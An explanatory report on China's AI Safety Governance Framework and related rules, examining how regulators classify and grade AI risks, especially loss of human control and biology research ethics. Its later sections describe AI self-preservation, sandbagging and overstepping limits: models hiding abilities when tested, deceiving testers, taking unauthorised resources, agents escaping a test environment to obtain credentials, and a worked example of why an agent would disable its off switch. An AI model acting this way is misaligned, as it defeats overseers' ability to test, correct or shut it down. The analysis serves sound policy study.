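# How Chinese regulators describe loss of control over AI and the erosion of research ethics in AI-enabled biology

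## The bodies that write China's AI risk documents and the words they use

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese catalogue of AI risks, with advice on how to handle them. TC260, a national standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024. Most of the entries concern familiar problems such as false output, leaked personal data and automated hacking. The two covered in this report, loss of control over AI and the erosion of research ethics in AI-enabled biology, are more unusual.

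One risk is that humans may some day lose control of AI systems. In version 2.0, the committee wrote of AI "competing with humanity for control", in the official English reprinted in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The other is that AI may weaken research ethics, meaning the norms and review procedures that decide which research people may do and with what safeguards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the same version warns of "new scientific ethics risks" in sensitive fields like biology and genetics. That phrase is a summary by two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, not the committee's own wording.

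An alarming line in a Chinese official document may be an order backed by penalties or advice from a working group. The two look much alike in English translation, so the document's author and type matter.

### Who writes, and what they can require

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024, the date on the document. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European standards project in China. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. All three versions came out during the national Cybersecurity Week, an annual publicity event, and each has an official English text.

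The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guides the project. Sheehan and Singer call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC has two names, one for the state and one for the Communist Party. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) lists it as a co-author under its Party name, the "Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission."

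The CAC can issue rules that bind companies directly. In April 2026 it issued a regulation on AI companions with four other agencies, which took effect on 15 July. AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, lists the main duties the regulation places on providers. They may not offer virtual partners to minors, and they need parental consent for users under 14.

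TC260, in full the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, drafts standards and publishes technical documents and research reports, but it cannot fine a company or close a service. Sources disagree on which body it belongs to. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) says the Standardization Administration formed it, while Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC. Both are right in a way, because the committee formally belongs to the standards system but takes guidance on content from the CAC. It recently set up a working group on AI safety. Concordia AI is a member, so its newsletter may not be a neutral source on the committee's importance.

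Responsibility for the drafting has moved between bodies. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, which normally detects cyber incidents and issues warnings, organised the drafting of version 2.0. According to the CAC's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CNCERT brought together specialist institutions, research institutes and companies. The acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, so some of the firms that receive the advice also helped to write it.

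The release notice for version 3.0 names two other bodies, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies (a research institute) and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Center. Neither makes rules. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, puts the number of participating institutes, universities and companies at 26.

People from both named bodies explained the new version to the state broadcaster in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the support centre, said that regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails still needs to be built up. The broadcaster reports that government departments write rules and standards and monitor risks, while companies carry the main responsibility and have to build safety into each stage of a product, from design to withdrawal.

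Some of the wording comes from President Xi Jinping. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns on AI risk, quotes a 2026 speech in which Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Principle 1.5 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the same list in the same order. The shared wording makes the subject politically safer for officials to take up, but it doesn't add to the document's legal force.

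Three ministries outside this circle hold powers that bear on the two warnings:

- **Industry.** The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses the devices that may connect to public telecoms networks. In November 2026 it announced tighter network-access management for devices that run AI agents, according to 中新网's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions also issued measures on ethics review for AI. Universities, research institutes and companies must now set up committees that examine projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a further round of expert review.
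- **Science.** The Ministry of Science and Technology looks after ethics review for research in general. Under trial measures from 2023, institutions in the life sciences, medicine and AI must have a review committee if their work touches ethically sensitive areas.
- **Health.** The National Health Commission supervises hospitals and medical research. Its rules require approval from an ethics committee for studies on people.

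The notice on version 3.0 mentions neither the science ministry nor the health commission, the authorities that can stop a biology experiment. It allows for unnamed contributors, so the two bodies may have helped write the text, including its warning about biology.

### The ladder of documents

Chinese rules have different levels of legal force, and a document's title usually shows its level. The table lists the levels from strongest to weakest.

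| Type of document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, and above everything below | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council, the central government | Binding nationwide | 2019 regulation on human genetic resources |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Binding within the issuer's field | 2026 regulation on AI companions |
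| Mandatory standard (code GB) | State standards authorities | Binding; nobody may sell a product that fails it | Standard for labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | State standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a rule or contract refers to it | Many of the standards that TC260 drafts |
| Policy opinion (意见) | State Council or ministries | Directs officials; creates no penalties by itself | May 2026 opinions on AI agents |
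| Technical framework | TC260 | Guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework |

China has no general AI law. In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University became the third group of Chinese legal scholars to publish a proposal for one, AI Safety China reports. Two articles in state media argued against the idea that month, one on the grounds that conditions "are not ripe".

The table's order doesn't always match a document's influence in practice. A policy opinion has little legal force against a company, but officials take their instructions from it, so it can easily matter more than a recommended standard that nobody has adopted. Opinions are also easy to misread as binding rules. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and MIIT issued one on AI agents, as part of what Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as the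 "AI plus" push to spread AI through the economy. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, drawing on Reuters, reported that "the rules require developers" to improve their ability to detect and block improper agent behaviour.

The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* suggests that the framework is not binding by itself. Most of its sentences use verbs such as "develop", "explore" or "improve" without naming who must act. It does mention filing requirements, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors, but regulators are to impose these "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so any legal force has to come from those other texts. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, written by Chinese lawyers, also classes the framework as a policy document, though one that shows where regulators are heading.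 A mandatory national standard on agent safety would be binding, and Outlook India reported in September 2026 that drafting of one had begun.

Standards can also be misread, because the letters in their code indicate their status. *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (祝, 2026), a report in the business outlet Yicai, describes a new series on how agents connect to each other as China's first national standards in that area. The series is numbered GB/Z 185—2026, and the Z marks a guiding technical document, which carries less weight than a recommended standard. The report also counts 146 national AI standard projects under way, but readers can infer little from that total alone about how many will be binding.

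The Framework ranks lowest in legal authority. The CAC's notice on version 2.0 classes it as a "technical document" of the committee. TC260 spoke of "essential technical guidance" when it released version 1.0, China Daily (2024) reported, and a law firm's note to clients, Mark (2024), *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, describes the guidance as non-binding. The status had not changed by version 3.0. In a state television interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter introduced it as a guiding document and not a mandatory law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, agreed, but added that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies against. Wen was speaking as an academic and not announcing policy.

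### Anquan: safety and security in one word

The Framework's title can be translated in two ways because Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English writers on AI tend to use "safety" for systems that do harm through accident or bad design, and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state. TC260 chose "Safety" for its English title, while Xinhua's report on version 1.0 and Mark's note both translate the same Chinese title as "security governance framework".

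The English text of version 1.0 switches between "safety" and "security". The principles put "equal emphasis on development and security", the next lines refer to "AI safety risks", and one heading uses both words, "Safety and security risks".

Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both list, among the "inherent safety risks" of AI, the danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. This will seem odd to an English reader who expects a chapter about faulty models, but it is unremarkable in Chinese because *anquan* covers both a secure supply of chips and a model that does not hallucinate. A Chinese official who praises "AI *anquan*" may therefore be thinking of runaway systems, hackers or American trade policy.

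### Shikong: three kinds of lost control

*Shikong* (失控) means "to lose control", but the word doesn't specify who loses control, or of what. Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote Tsinghua CISS's glossary entry on the term, found no established definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature. Li proposed that an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is so broad that a chatbot inventing a court case would meet it. The official texts are not much stricter, and they apply the word to three quite different situations.

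The gravest of these risks is loss of human control (*shikong*), in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be a system that copied itself to other computers and kept running after its operators tried to shut it down. Version 2.0 has a principle on preventing *shikong* that refers to risks to "the survival and development of humanity". The best-known clause on this danger, the one about competition for control, does not contain the word. Its heading uses 脱离人类控制, "breaking away from human control", so a search for *shikong* alone would miss it. English translations also vary. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article (Jiang, 2025), describes AI "vying with humanity for control", which is another translation of the same Chinese sentence and does not indicate a change in policy.

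Operational loss of control is more limited. An AI agent exceeds its permissions or strays from its task, but its owners can still switch it off. Mondaq's article includes a fitting example under the heading of tool misuse, in which a customer-service agent that should only look up orders has too much access and starts to issue refunds. Principle 1.5 of version 3.0 uses the phrase 智能体行为失控, "behavioural loss of control in agents", in this sense, and the May 2026 opinions use a similar phrase, "loss of operational control".

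Li took the definition of behavioural loss of control in Tsinghua CISS's glossary from a 2025 white paper by China Telecom, Huawei, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and others, not from a regulator. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025) describes that white paper's release. The everyday sense of the term predates the current excitement about agents. TC260 listed "loss of control" in version 1.0, alongside interruptions and degraded performance, as something that might happen to AI in self-driving cars or medical diagnosis.

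Version 2.0 contains an entry on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The worry is that a model's training data include the basic science of such weapons, so a terrorist could use the model, together with a tool that retrieves further documents, to learn how to make one. "Loss of control" here means that governments lose control over dangerous knowledge, even though the model does what its user asks.

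## How the frameworks sort and grade AI risks

The different kinds of lost control appear in different places in the Framework because TC260 sorts risks by where they come from. Version 3.0 has three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, application risks come from how people use it, and derivative risks are the technology's wider effects on society. Since 2025 the Framework has also had a scheme for grading risks from low to extremely serious.

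### Three classes of risk

TC260 derives the classes from three descriptions of AI. AI is a product of information technology, made of models, algorithms, data and computing equipment, all of which inevitably have defects. It is also a tool, which people can misuse by accident or on purpose. Finally, it is a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, so it affects social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control.

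Hallucination is a typical inherent risk, because a statistical model will sometimes make things up even if nobody attacks or misuses it. In data poisoning, an attacker makes the output unreliable by tampering with the training data, or with the web pages and stored memories that an agent consults later. TC260 also counts this as inherent even though it takes an attacker, presumably because the weakness lies in how models learn.

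Application risks depend on what people use a system for. An agent with too many permissions may carry out sensitive operations that nobody authorised. A robot in a factory or an operating theatre may injure someone because its model hallucinated or its sensors misread the scene.

Derivative risks usually have no single fault or culprit behind them. Jiang quotes two examples from version 2.0. One is a marked fall in demand for traditional labour as capital, technology and data gain importance. The other is the disorderly construction of computing centres, which uses up electricity, land and water.

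The official English name for this class is inconsistent. The contents list of version 3.0 calls the risks "secondary" in one place and "derivative" where it lists their countermeasures, but the Chinese term is 衍生安全风险 in both. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used the same vocabulary the day after the release, when he said that Beijing took AI's inherent and secondary risks seriously, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Calling a risk "secondary" doesn't indicate how serious it is, since the class includes both the strain on water supplies and the possible escape of AI from human control.

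Chinese documents do not all use the same three classes. According to Mondaq, the May 2026 opinions on AI agents divide risks into inherent, supply-chain and application-derived risks. Version 3.0, published four months later, puts supply-chain risk inside the inherent class. A company following both documents has to match up the categories itself.

### From risk to countermeasure

According to Xinhua's notice, the core logic of version 3.0 is "risk classification, technical response, comprehensive governance". Each of the three classes of risk has a section of technical countermeasures with a matching heading. The governance measures come afterwards, under headings such as top-level design, regulatory sandboxes and safety management, which don't correspond to the three classes.

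Weapons knowledge is an example of how the scheme is meant to work. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists the risk that AI greatly reduces the skill a non-expert needs to design, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. On the technical side, it calls for developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of the training material and to improve their ability to trace what customers finally use a system for. On the governance side, it calls for stronger management of end use and special requirements for particular users and situations. The framework puts the training-data measure under inherent risks, although the danger itself is an application risk. This makes practical sense because developers can filter training data before anyone uses the system.

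Other risks are paired with much weaker countermeasures. Version 1.0 warned of "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" under "ethical risks", a group with only two countermeasures. One was to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, which has nothing to do with control. The other was to equip AI in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, with efficient emergency controls. Neither would have covered a system that started copying itself in an ordinary software company. Version 2.0 added circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, which Sheehan and Singer describe as a response to loss of control.

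Sheehan and Singer are also dissatisfied with how version 2.0 addresses open-source risks. A flaw in a freely available base model can spread to every product built on it. The proposed countermeasure is to better assess how such flaws spread, which more or less restates the problem as a task.

The Chinese text of version 3.0 also gives about three pages to technical countermeasures for application risks and about one page to those for derivative risks. The difference is unsurprising, because software cannot reverse some derivative risks, such as falling demand for labour. But loss of human control is also classed as a derivative risk, and technical work could matter a great deal there.

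Testing combines the technical and governance sides. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told CCTV News that companies should evaluate their own systems, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should re-examine some of them. Li also wanted the content and scope of tests to change as the technology does. A regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under controlled conditions, is meant to leave room for mistakes.

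Version 1.0 gave separate guidelines to model developers, service providers, users in key areas and general users. SESEC notes that version 2.0 replaced these with guidelines for each stage of a system's life. Version 3.0 keeps that approach, with chapters on development, deployment, operation and use. The newer arrangement is probably easier for companies to apply, because one company often fills several of the roles listed in version 1.0.

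### What moved and what the drafters added

| Risk | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Application class, under "ethical risks" | Derivative class | Derivative class |
| Agent misbehaviour | No entry of its own | Text describes agents, but no separate heading | Application class, under its own heading; a related entry on models in the inherent class |
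| Weapons knowledge | Application class, under "real-world risks" | Application class, among real-world threats | No reported change |
| Research ethics in biology | No entry | Derivative class | No reported change |

Jiang wrote in China Daily that version 2.0 introduced the derivative class "for the first time". Version 1.0 supports this. TC260 wrote there that it identified risks "from two perspectives: the technology itself and its application", and it listed 26 risks, 13 in each class. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed by CCTV News, also said that attention to derivative risks began with version 2.0.

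Much of the content of this class was already in version 1.0. The "ethical risks" group there had three entries, on discrimination and unequal access to AI, on challenges to the traditional social order, and on uncontrollable AI. SESEC lists the amplification of bias among the derivative risks of version 2.0, and Jiang lists the other two. The sentence about employment, childbirth and education upsetting the social order is almost the same in both versions. The drafters seem to have turned a subgroup into a separate class and enlarged it. The additions included labour markets, natural resources, emotional dependence on human-like AI, and research ethics.

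Loss of human control fits better in its new place. Version 1.0 traced all risks to technical flaws or misuse, but a system could try to seize power without anyone misusing it. The move doesn't prove that officials now consider the danger more urgent. However, Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, saw a "major leap" in version 2.0, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, which suggests that the CAC was comfortable with this reading, but it remains one scholar's interpretation.

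This report relies on descriptions of version 2.0 to place its two biology-related items. Jiang includes weapons knowledge among "real-world threats", which matches an application heading in version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer discuss research ethics together with the broader social risks, and Wang says the new section brings scientific activity into the scope of AI safety. Summaries of the changes in version 3.0 by Wen and by OhmyNews focus on agents and robots and don't mention either item moving, which is only weak evidence that both stayed where they were.

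In version 1.0, the entry on weapons knowledge also covered cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. The title of the version 2.0 entry doesn't mention them, and version 3.0 has a separate heading for AI's impact on cybersecurity.

The largest visible change in version 3.0 is the treatment of agents. Agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) now have their own headings among the application risks. TC260 divides agent risks into four groups: identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. The part on robots uses *shikong* in yet another way, to describe a single unit in an automated warehouse or drone swarm going out of control, which may set off failures across the whole system.

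A less conspicuous addition that may matter more is the inherent class's new entry on model behaviour that "departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). It covers models that take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. Version 1.0 listed AI acquiring external resources by itself as a future danger, in the same sentence as self-awareness and seizing control from humans. Version 3.0 treats similar conduct as a defect of existing models and cites industry reports of actual cases. Developers can therefore test before release for some of what was previously considered a distant scenario.

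As a result, related behaviour can now fall into any of the three classes. A model that disables its own shutdown script has an inherent flaw. An agent that carries out a cyberattack to complete a legitimate task is an application risk. AI escaping human control altogether would be a derivative risk. The boundaries are blurred, and one incident could easily involve all three.

### The drafters' reasons

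TC260 stated in version 1.0 of the Framework that rapid changes in AI, and in people's understanding of its risks, would require continual updates.

According to Jiang, the preface to version 2.0 attributes the update to technical progress "beyond expectation". Reasoning models had become far more capable, and small open-source models had made it much easier for anyone to run a powerful system. Lin (2025) gives the same reason in more general terms in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, writing that fast progress had brought both opportunities and growing risks.

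The preface to version 3.0 gives a longer list of developments. Models can plan longer tasks and remember more, and agents can use tools and work across several apps. AI has moved from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". Cyberattacks are becoming more automated, and network problems increasingly cause damage in the physical world. Wen gives a similar reason for the separate headings for agents and robots, arguing that information systems used to represent real-world events in virtual space, but an agent's actions there now affect the real world.

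The preface also cites signs that AI is speeding up its own development through self-optimisation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. The drafters ask whether the speed and direction of this process could exceed what humans can foresee and control, and they call for vigilance. Their reasons for the update are agents, cybersecurity and self-improvement, and do not include biology.

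### Three factors and five levels

Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. A list that long isn't much help to a regulator with limited staff, and grading is supposed to show where effort should go.

In Version 1.0, TC260 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and testing them according to their risk level, but gave little detail. It also proposed a register for systems that operated in specific industries or whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", which it did not quantify.

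Version 2.0 introduced three factors for grading risk, namely the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. SESEC lists five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The official release statement, as carried by etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】《人工智能安全治理框架》2.0版發布* (2025), mentioned only "exploring" risk grading, so the drafters evidently regarded the scheme as provisional. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for risk grading. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and added that its drafters wanted sector regulators to adapt it.

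Version 3.0 has the same three factors and an appendix on grading principles. SESEC described five levels a year earlier, so OhmyNews can't be right that they are new in this version. OhmyNews also lists detailed rules for each industry as an addition, and these may well be more developed than before. 央视新闻 reports a stronger emphasis on grading and on matching countermeasures to the level of risk. Version 3.0 therefore seems to shift the emphasis and add detail while keeping the basic design of 2.0.

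The names of the levels only show their order. To assign a product to a level, a company also needs criteria that fit its business. According to OhmyNews, these criteria are supposed to be developed in stages, with the Framework informing national standards, the standards informing industry rules, and the rules informing each company's own grading.

In their ordinary sense, "application scenario" means what a system does and where, "level of intelligence" means how capable it is, and "scale" means how widely people use it. A language model poses less risk when it recommends films than when it helps run a power station. A grade based on these factors applies to a particular use of AI, so one model can have several grades at once. A product's grade can also rise because it has become popular, even though its software hasn't changed.

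### A worked example: a protein tool and a popular agent

The ratings in the following comparison are invented for illustration and are not official. The first system is a protein-design tool used in one laboratory. It proposes amino acid sequences that should fold into a protein with a desired function, such as a better enzyme. The second is a general-purpose agent that books travel, answers email and makes small payments for millions of users.

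| Factor | Protein-design tool | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Biological research, a sensitive field | Mostly everyday tasks, some with money involved |
| Level of intelligence | Narrow; suggests designs but takes no actions | Broad; plans tasks and uses tools |
| Scale of use | About ten researchers | Millions of people |
| Plausible result | Low or moderate | Considerable or major |

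This ranking is sensible for everyday harm because the scale factor accounts for small losses that add up across many users. Suppose the agent has five million users who each give it ten tasks a day, and one task in a million goes wrong and costs somebody $200. That makes 50 accidents a day and a yearly loss of about $3.65 million, which is large enough to justify a regulator's attention even though no single accident is a disaster.

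The protein tool, by contrast, does no harm in almost every year. But suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance each year that somebody uses it to make a pathogen more dangerous, and that the resulting outbreak costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $10 million a year, nearly three times the agent's, even though the tool has only ten users. Nobody can measure that probability well, yet the ranking depends on it. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss falls to $1 million a year and the agent is the bigger problem again.

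The three factors do not include the probability of a harm or its maximum size. The application scenario can partly stand in for size, because a regulator may treat all of biology as sensitive, but the field includes both enzymes for washing powder and proteins from dangerous viruses. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, starts from something more specific, the capabilities of a biological model that could serve harmful as well as useful ends.

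The grade also depends on how a regulator combines the factors. If it averages them, the protein tool's small scale and narrow intelligence will lower its grade, but if one high rating is enough, the tool gets a high grade because of its field. The register proposed in version 1.0 worked the second way, since a system qualified if it was powerful enough or belonged to a listed industry. Such a rule catches more dangerous tools but also burdens many harmless ones. Scale can also change suddenly. If the laboratory puts its tool online for anyone to download, a grade that assumes ten users will be out of date that day.

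Adding probability to the scheme wouldn't automatically help with extreme risks, because ranking risks by likelihood without considering the size of the damage tends to put rare catastrophes near the bottom. An issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes a major state-affiliated think tank's report on loss of control over artificial general intelligence, AI that would match humans across most tasks. The think tank acknowledged the risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

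Some Chinese developers grade by capability instead. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises a three-level policy published by the AI company DeepSeek. A model weaker than the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) belongs to the lowest level, and DeepSeek may release it with open weights too. A model that equals or beats the best open-weight model but trails the global frontier needs an analysis of red lines, strict safeguards and explicit approval before release. DeepSeek may not publish the parameters of a frontier model unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety.

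These levels don't depend on the number of users, so DeepSeek can grade a model before it has any customers. This helps with open-weight models, which a developer can't recall after release. But the policy covers only DeepSeek's own models, so it would not apply to a specialised protein tool from a university laboratory. A sector rule under the Framework would be more useful for such a tool. It could, for instance, assign a high level to any tool that can redesign parts of dangerous viruses, however few people use it.

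## The scenario of AI escaping human control

AI escaping human control would probably do more damage than any other risk in the Framework, but it is also among the risks with the least evidence. TC260 describes the scenario in about one sentence in each of versions 1.0 and 2.0.

### The clause in three versions

In version 1.0, TC260 listed a risk that AI would acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek outside power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". The sentence in version 2.0, as Jiang quotes it in English, has nearly the same list but starts with "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" and ends with AI "vying with humanity for control".

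"Vying" sounds milder than "seize", but the difference probably comes from the translators. Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, gives version 1.0 the milder ending too. The leap is the only addition that clearly doesn't come from translation.

In the opening of version 3.0's chapter on risks, TC260 writes that AI "may even" break away from human control. It doesn't describe how this would happen there, so the sentence in version 2.0 is more useful for examining the steps.

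The drafters may not have meant a chain of causes. In Digi24, the leap happens before the other steps, while Jiang's punctuation makes them look like part of it. If the sentence describes a chain, breaking any link would prevent the outcome, but if it only lists worrying things that AI might do, stopping one may not help much with the rest.

### From a leap in intelligence to a contest for control

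A "leap" could mean that a system becomes far more capable within days, or that its developers suddenly discover abilities it has had for months. In both cases, people lose time they could have used to prepare.

Suppose evaluators test a developer's models every six months. The newest model will be at most about 1.4 times as capable as the last one tested if capability doubles every year, but up to 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Nobody can measure capability on a single scale like this, but safeguards that are adequate at the slower rate could easily be useless at the faster one.

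Developers can look for leaps by testing a model repeatedly during training. But TC260 notes in version 3.0 that some models have lowered their performance after detecting a test, and a model that did this consistently could hide a leap from its developers.

AI can acquire outside resources without a leap in intelligence. Zheng Youde describes a recent case in a commentary for the business outlet Yicai, *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026). During an internal test at the American company OpenAI, agents broke out of their isolated environment and obtained credentials for systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were existing models, and explaining what they did doesn't require a theory of superintelligence.

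Resources include computing time, money, accounts and data. An agent receives some of these to do its job, so the warning sign is its acquiring resources that nobody authorised. Acquiring resources is probably the easiest step to observe, because it leaves traces in cloud bills, login records and network traffic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes monitoring for loss of control with "indications and warning", a method from intelligence work in which analysts agree in advance which signs to watch for.

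Self-replication depends on the step before it because a copy needs a computer to run on. The copy also needs the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would take more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Staff at a well-monitored data centre would have a fair chance of noticing the transfer.

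But an open-weight model wouldn't have to copy its weights out of the developer's servers, because they are already on the internet. It would still need hardware and the skill to set up a working copy. Developers can test for that skill in a closed environment. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025).

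"External power" in the clause means influence over the world outside the system. It can be hard to distinguish from resources. An agent that takes a password to finish one task has acquired a resource, but keeping the password afterwards because access may be useful later looks more like seeking power. An observer could therefore check whether an agent keeps permissions it no longer needs or interferes with attempts to reduce them.

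A system could seek power without copying itself, for instance if its owners had already connected it to a bank's payment system. Copying itself would mainly make the system harder to stop.

The last step, competition for control, begins only when people try to take control back and the system prevents them. The Singaporean newspaper Zaobao, in *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* (2026), distinguishes a single intrusion from a system's ability to hold resources for a long time and block human intervention. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, similarly distinguishes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

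Zaobao also cites the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which found that existing AI lacked the full set of abilities needed for complete loss of control. The newspaper points out that this finding reflects the technology at that time. The Hugging Face intrusion happened five months later, and stronger models have come out since. The intrusion is good evidence that AI systems can take outside resources without permission, but not that they can keep them against determined opposition.

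Zheng makes much the same point by distinguishing between facts, risk judgements and policy choices. The agents' escape from a test is a fact. Whether this could happen in ordinary use, and how far it would spread, is a judgement about risk. Whether to pause research is a policy choice, and Zheng doesn't think a few incidents under test conditions can settle it.

### Whether self-awareness is necessary

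The drafters list self-awareness between replication and power-seeking. It is the strangest item on their list, since a system can resist correction without being self-aware in any deep sense. Zhang and colleagues describe loss of control as an AI evading its creators, acquiring resources, replicating and amassing power, a scenario that makes sense without mentioning self-awareness.

A toy example shows why an AI agent might disable its off switch. The agent gets one point for finishing a task, and there is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.7. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 1. Any program that picks the action with the higher expected score will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death or inner life. It only has to predict that it can't finish the task once it is switched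 off.

The designers could subtract points for tampering, but only when they catch it. If the penalty is *c* points and the probability of detection is *p*, tampering has an expected score of 1 − *pc*, so leaving the switch alone scores better only if *pc* is greater than 0.3. If the designers catch one attempt in ten, the penalty has to be more than three points, or three times the reward for the whole task. Real language models don't do this calculation before they act, but training that rewards finished tasks can still push them toward tampering.

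Zeng Yi, a professor of AI at Renmin University, gave a less mathematical version of this argument to the state broadcaster in 央视新闻's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026). He said that people sometimes solve problems by immoral means, and that AI learns these methods from the many examples online. In his view, the real risk of AI is that such a system solves problems in unacceptable ways without intending to hurt anyone.

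TC260 gives a similar explanation in Version 3.0, in its entry on models whose behaviour departs from expectations. The entry says that models may break rules and get around safeguards "to complete a task or goal" (为完成任务或者目标). It doesn't mention self-awareness.

The escape clause can be read more charitably if "self-awareness" means that a system has accurate information about itself, such as whether it is being tested, where its weights are and who can switch it off. Researchers can test for this. It is also relevant to the danger, because a model can't hide its abilities only from evaluators unless it can tell when they are watching, and a system that planned to compete with humans would be unlikely to succeed if it didn't know it could be switched off.

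On this reading, self-awareness makes resistance more effective and harder to detect, but it isn't strictly necessary, because the agent in the toy example only needs to recognise the switch as an obstacle. The drafters could also reply that they never called self-awareness necessary and were only listing things that might happen together.

This is a reasonable defence of the drafters, but many readers will not take the word in such a technical sense. Jiang introduces the clause as a warning that AI self-awareness cannot be ruled out, and Geopolitechs lists "AI self-awareness" as a risk by itself. A regulator who takes the word to mean consciousness might wait for signs of it, which nobody knows how to measure, and overlook conduct that can already be measured. Version 3.0's separate entry on conduct makes this mistake less likely.

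### Self-improvement, catastrophe and the principle of control

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI has "already shown" (已显现) a tendency toward recursive self-improvement, which is a possible cause of the leap. By contrast, the clause in version 2.0 on AI escaping human control describes a future possibility that "cannot be excluded".

Whether a self-improving AI improves too fast for humans to control depends largely on whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose the first round makes a system 10% better at AI research. If every later round also adds 10%, the system is more than ten times as good after 25 rounds. If each round instead adds half as much as the one before, the total improvement never gets much above 21%. A sudden leap becomes more plausible if the gains hold up and the rounds also get shorter.

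The drafters also worry about the direction of progress, which could be a problem even if improvement is slow. A model that helps train its successor might pass on a flaw its developers have not found, and the flaw would become harder to trace with each generation.

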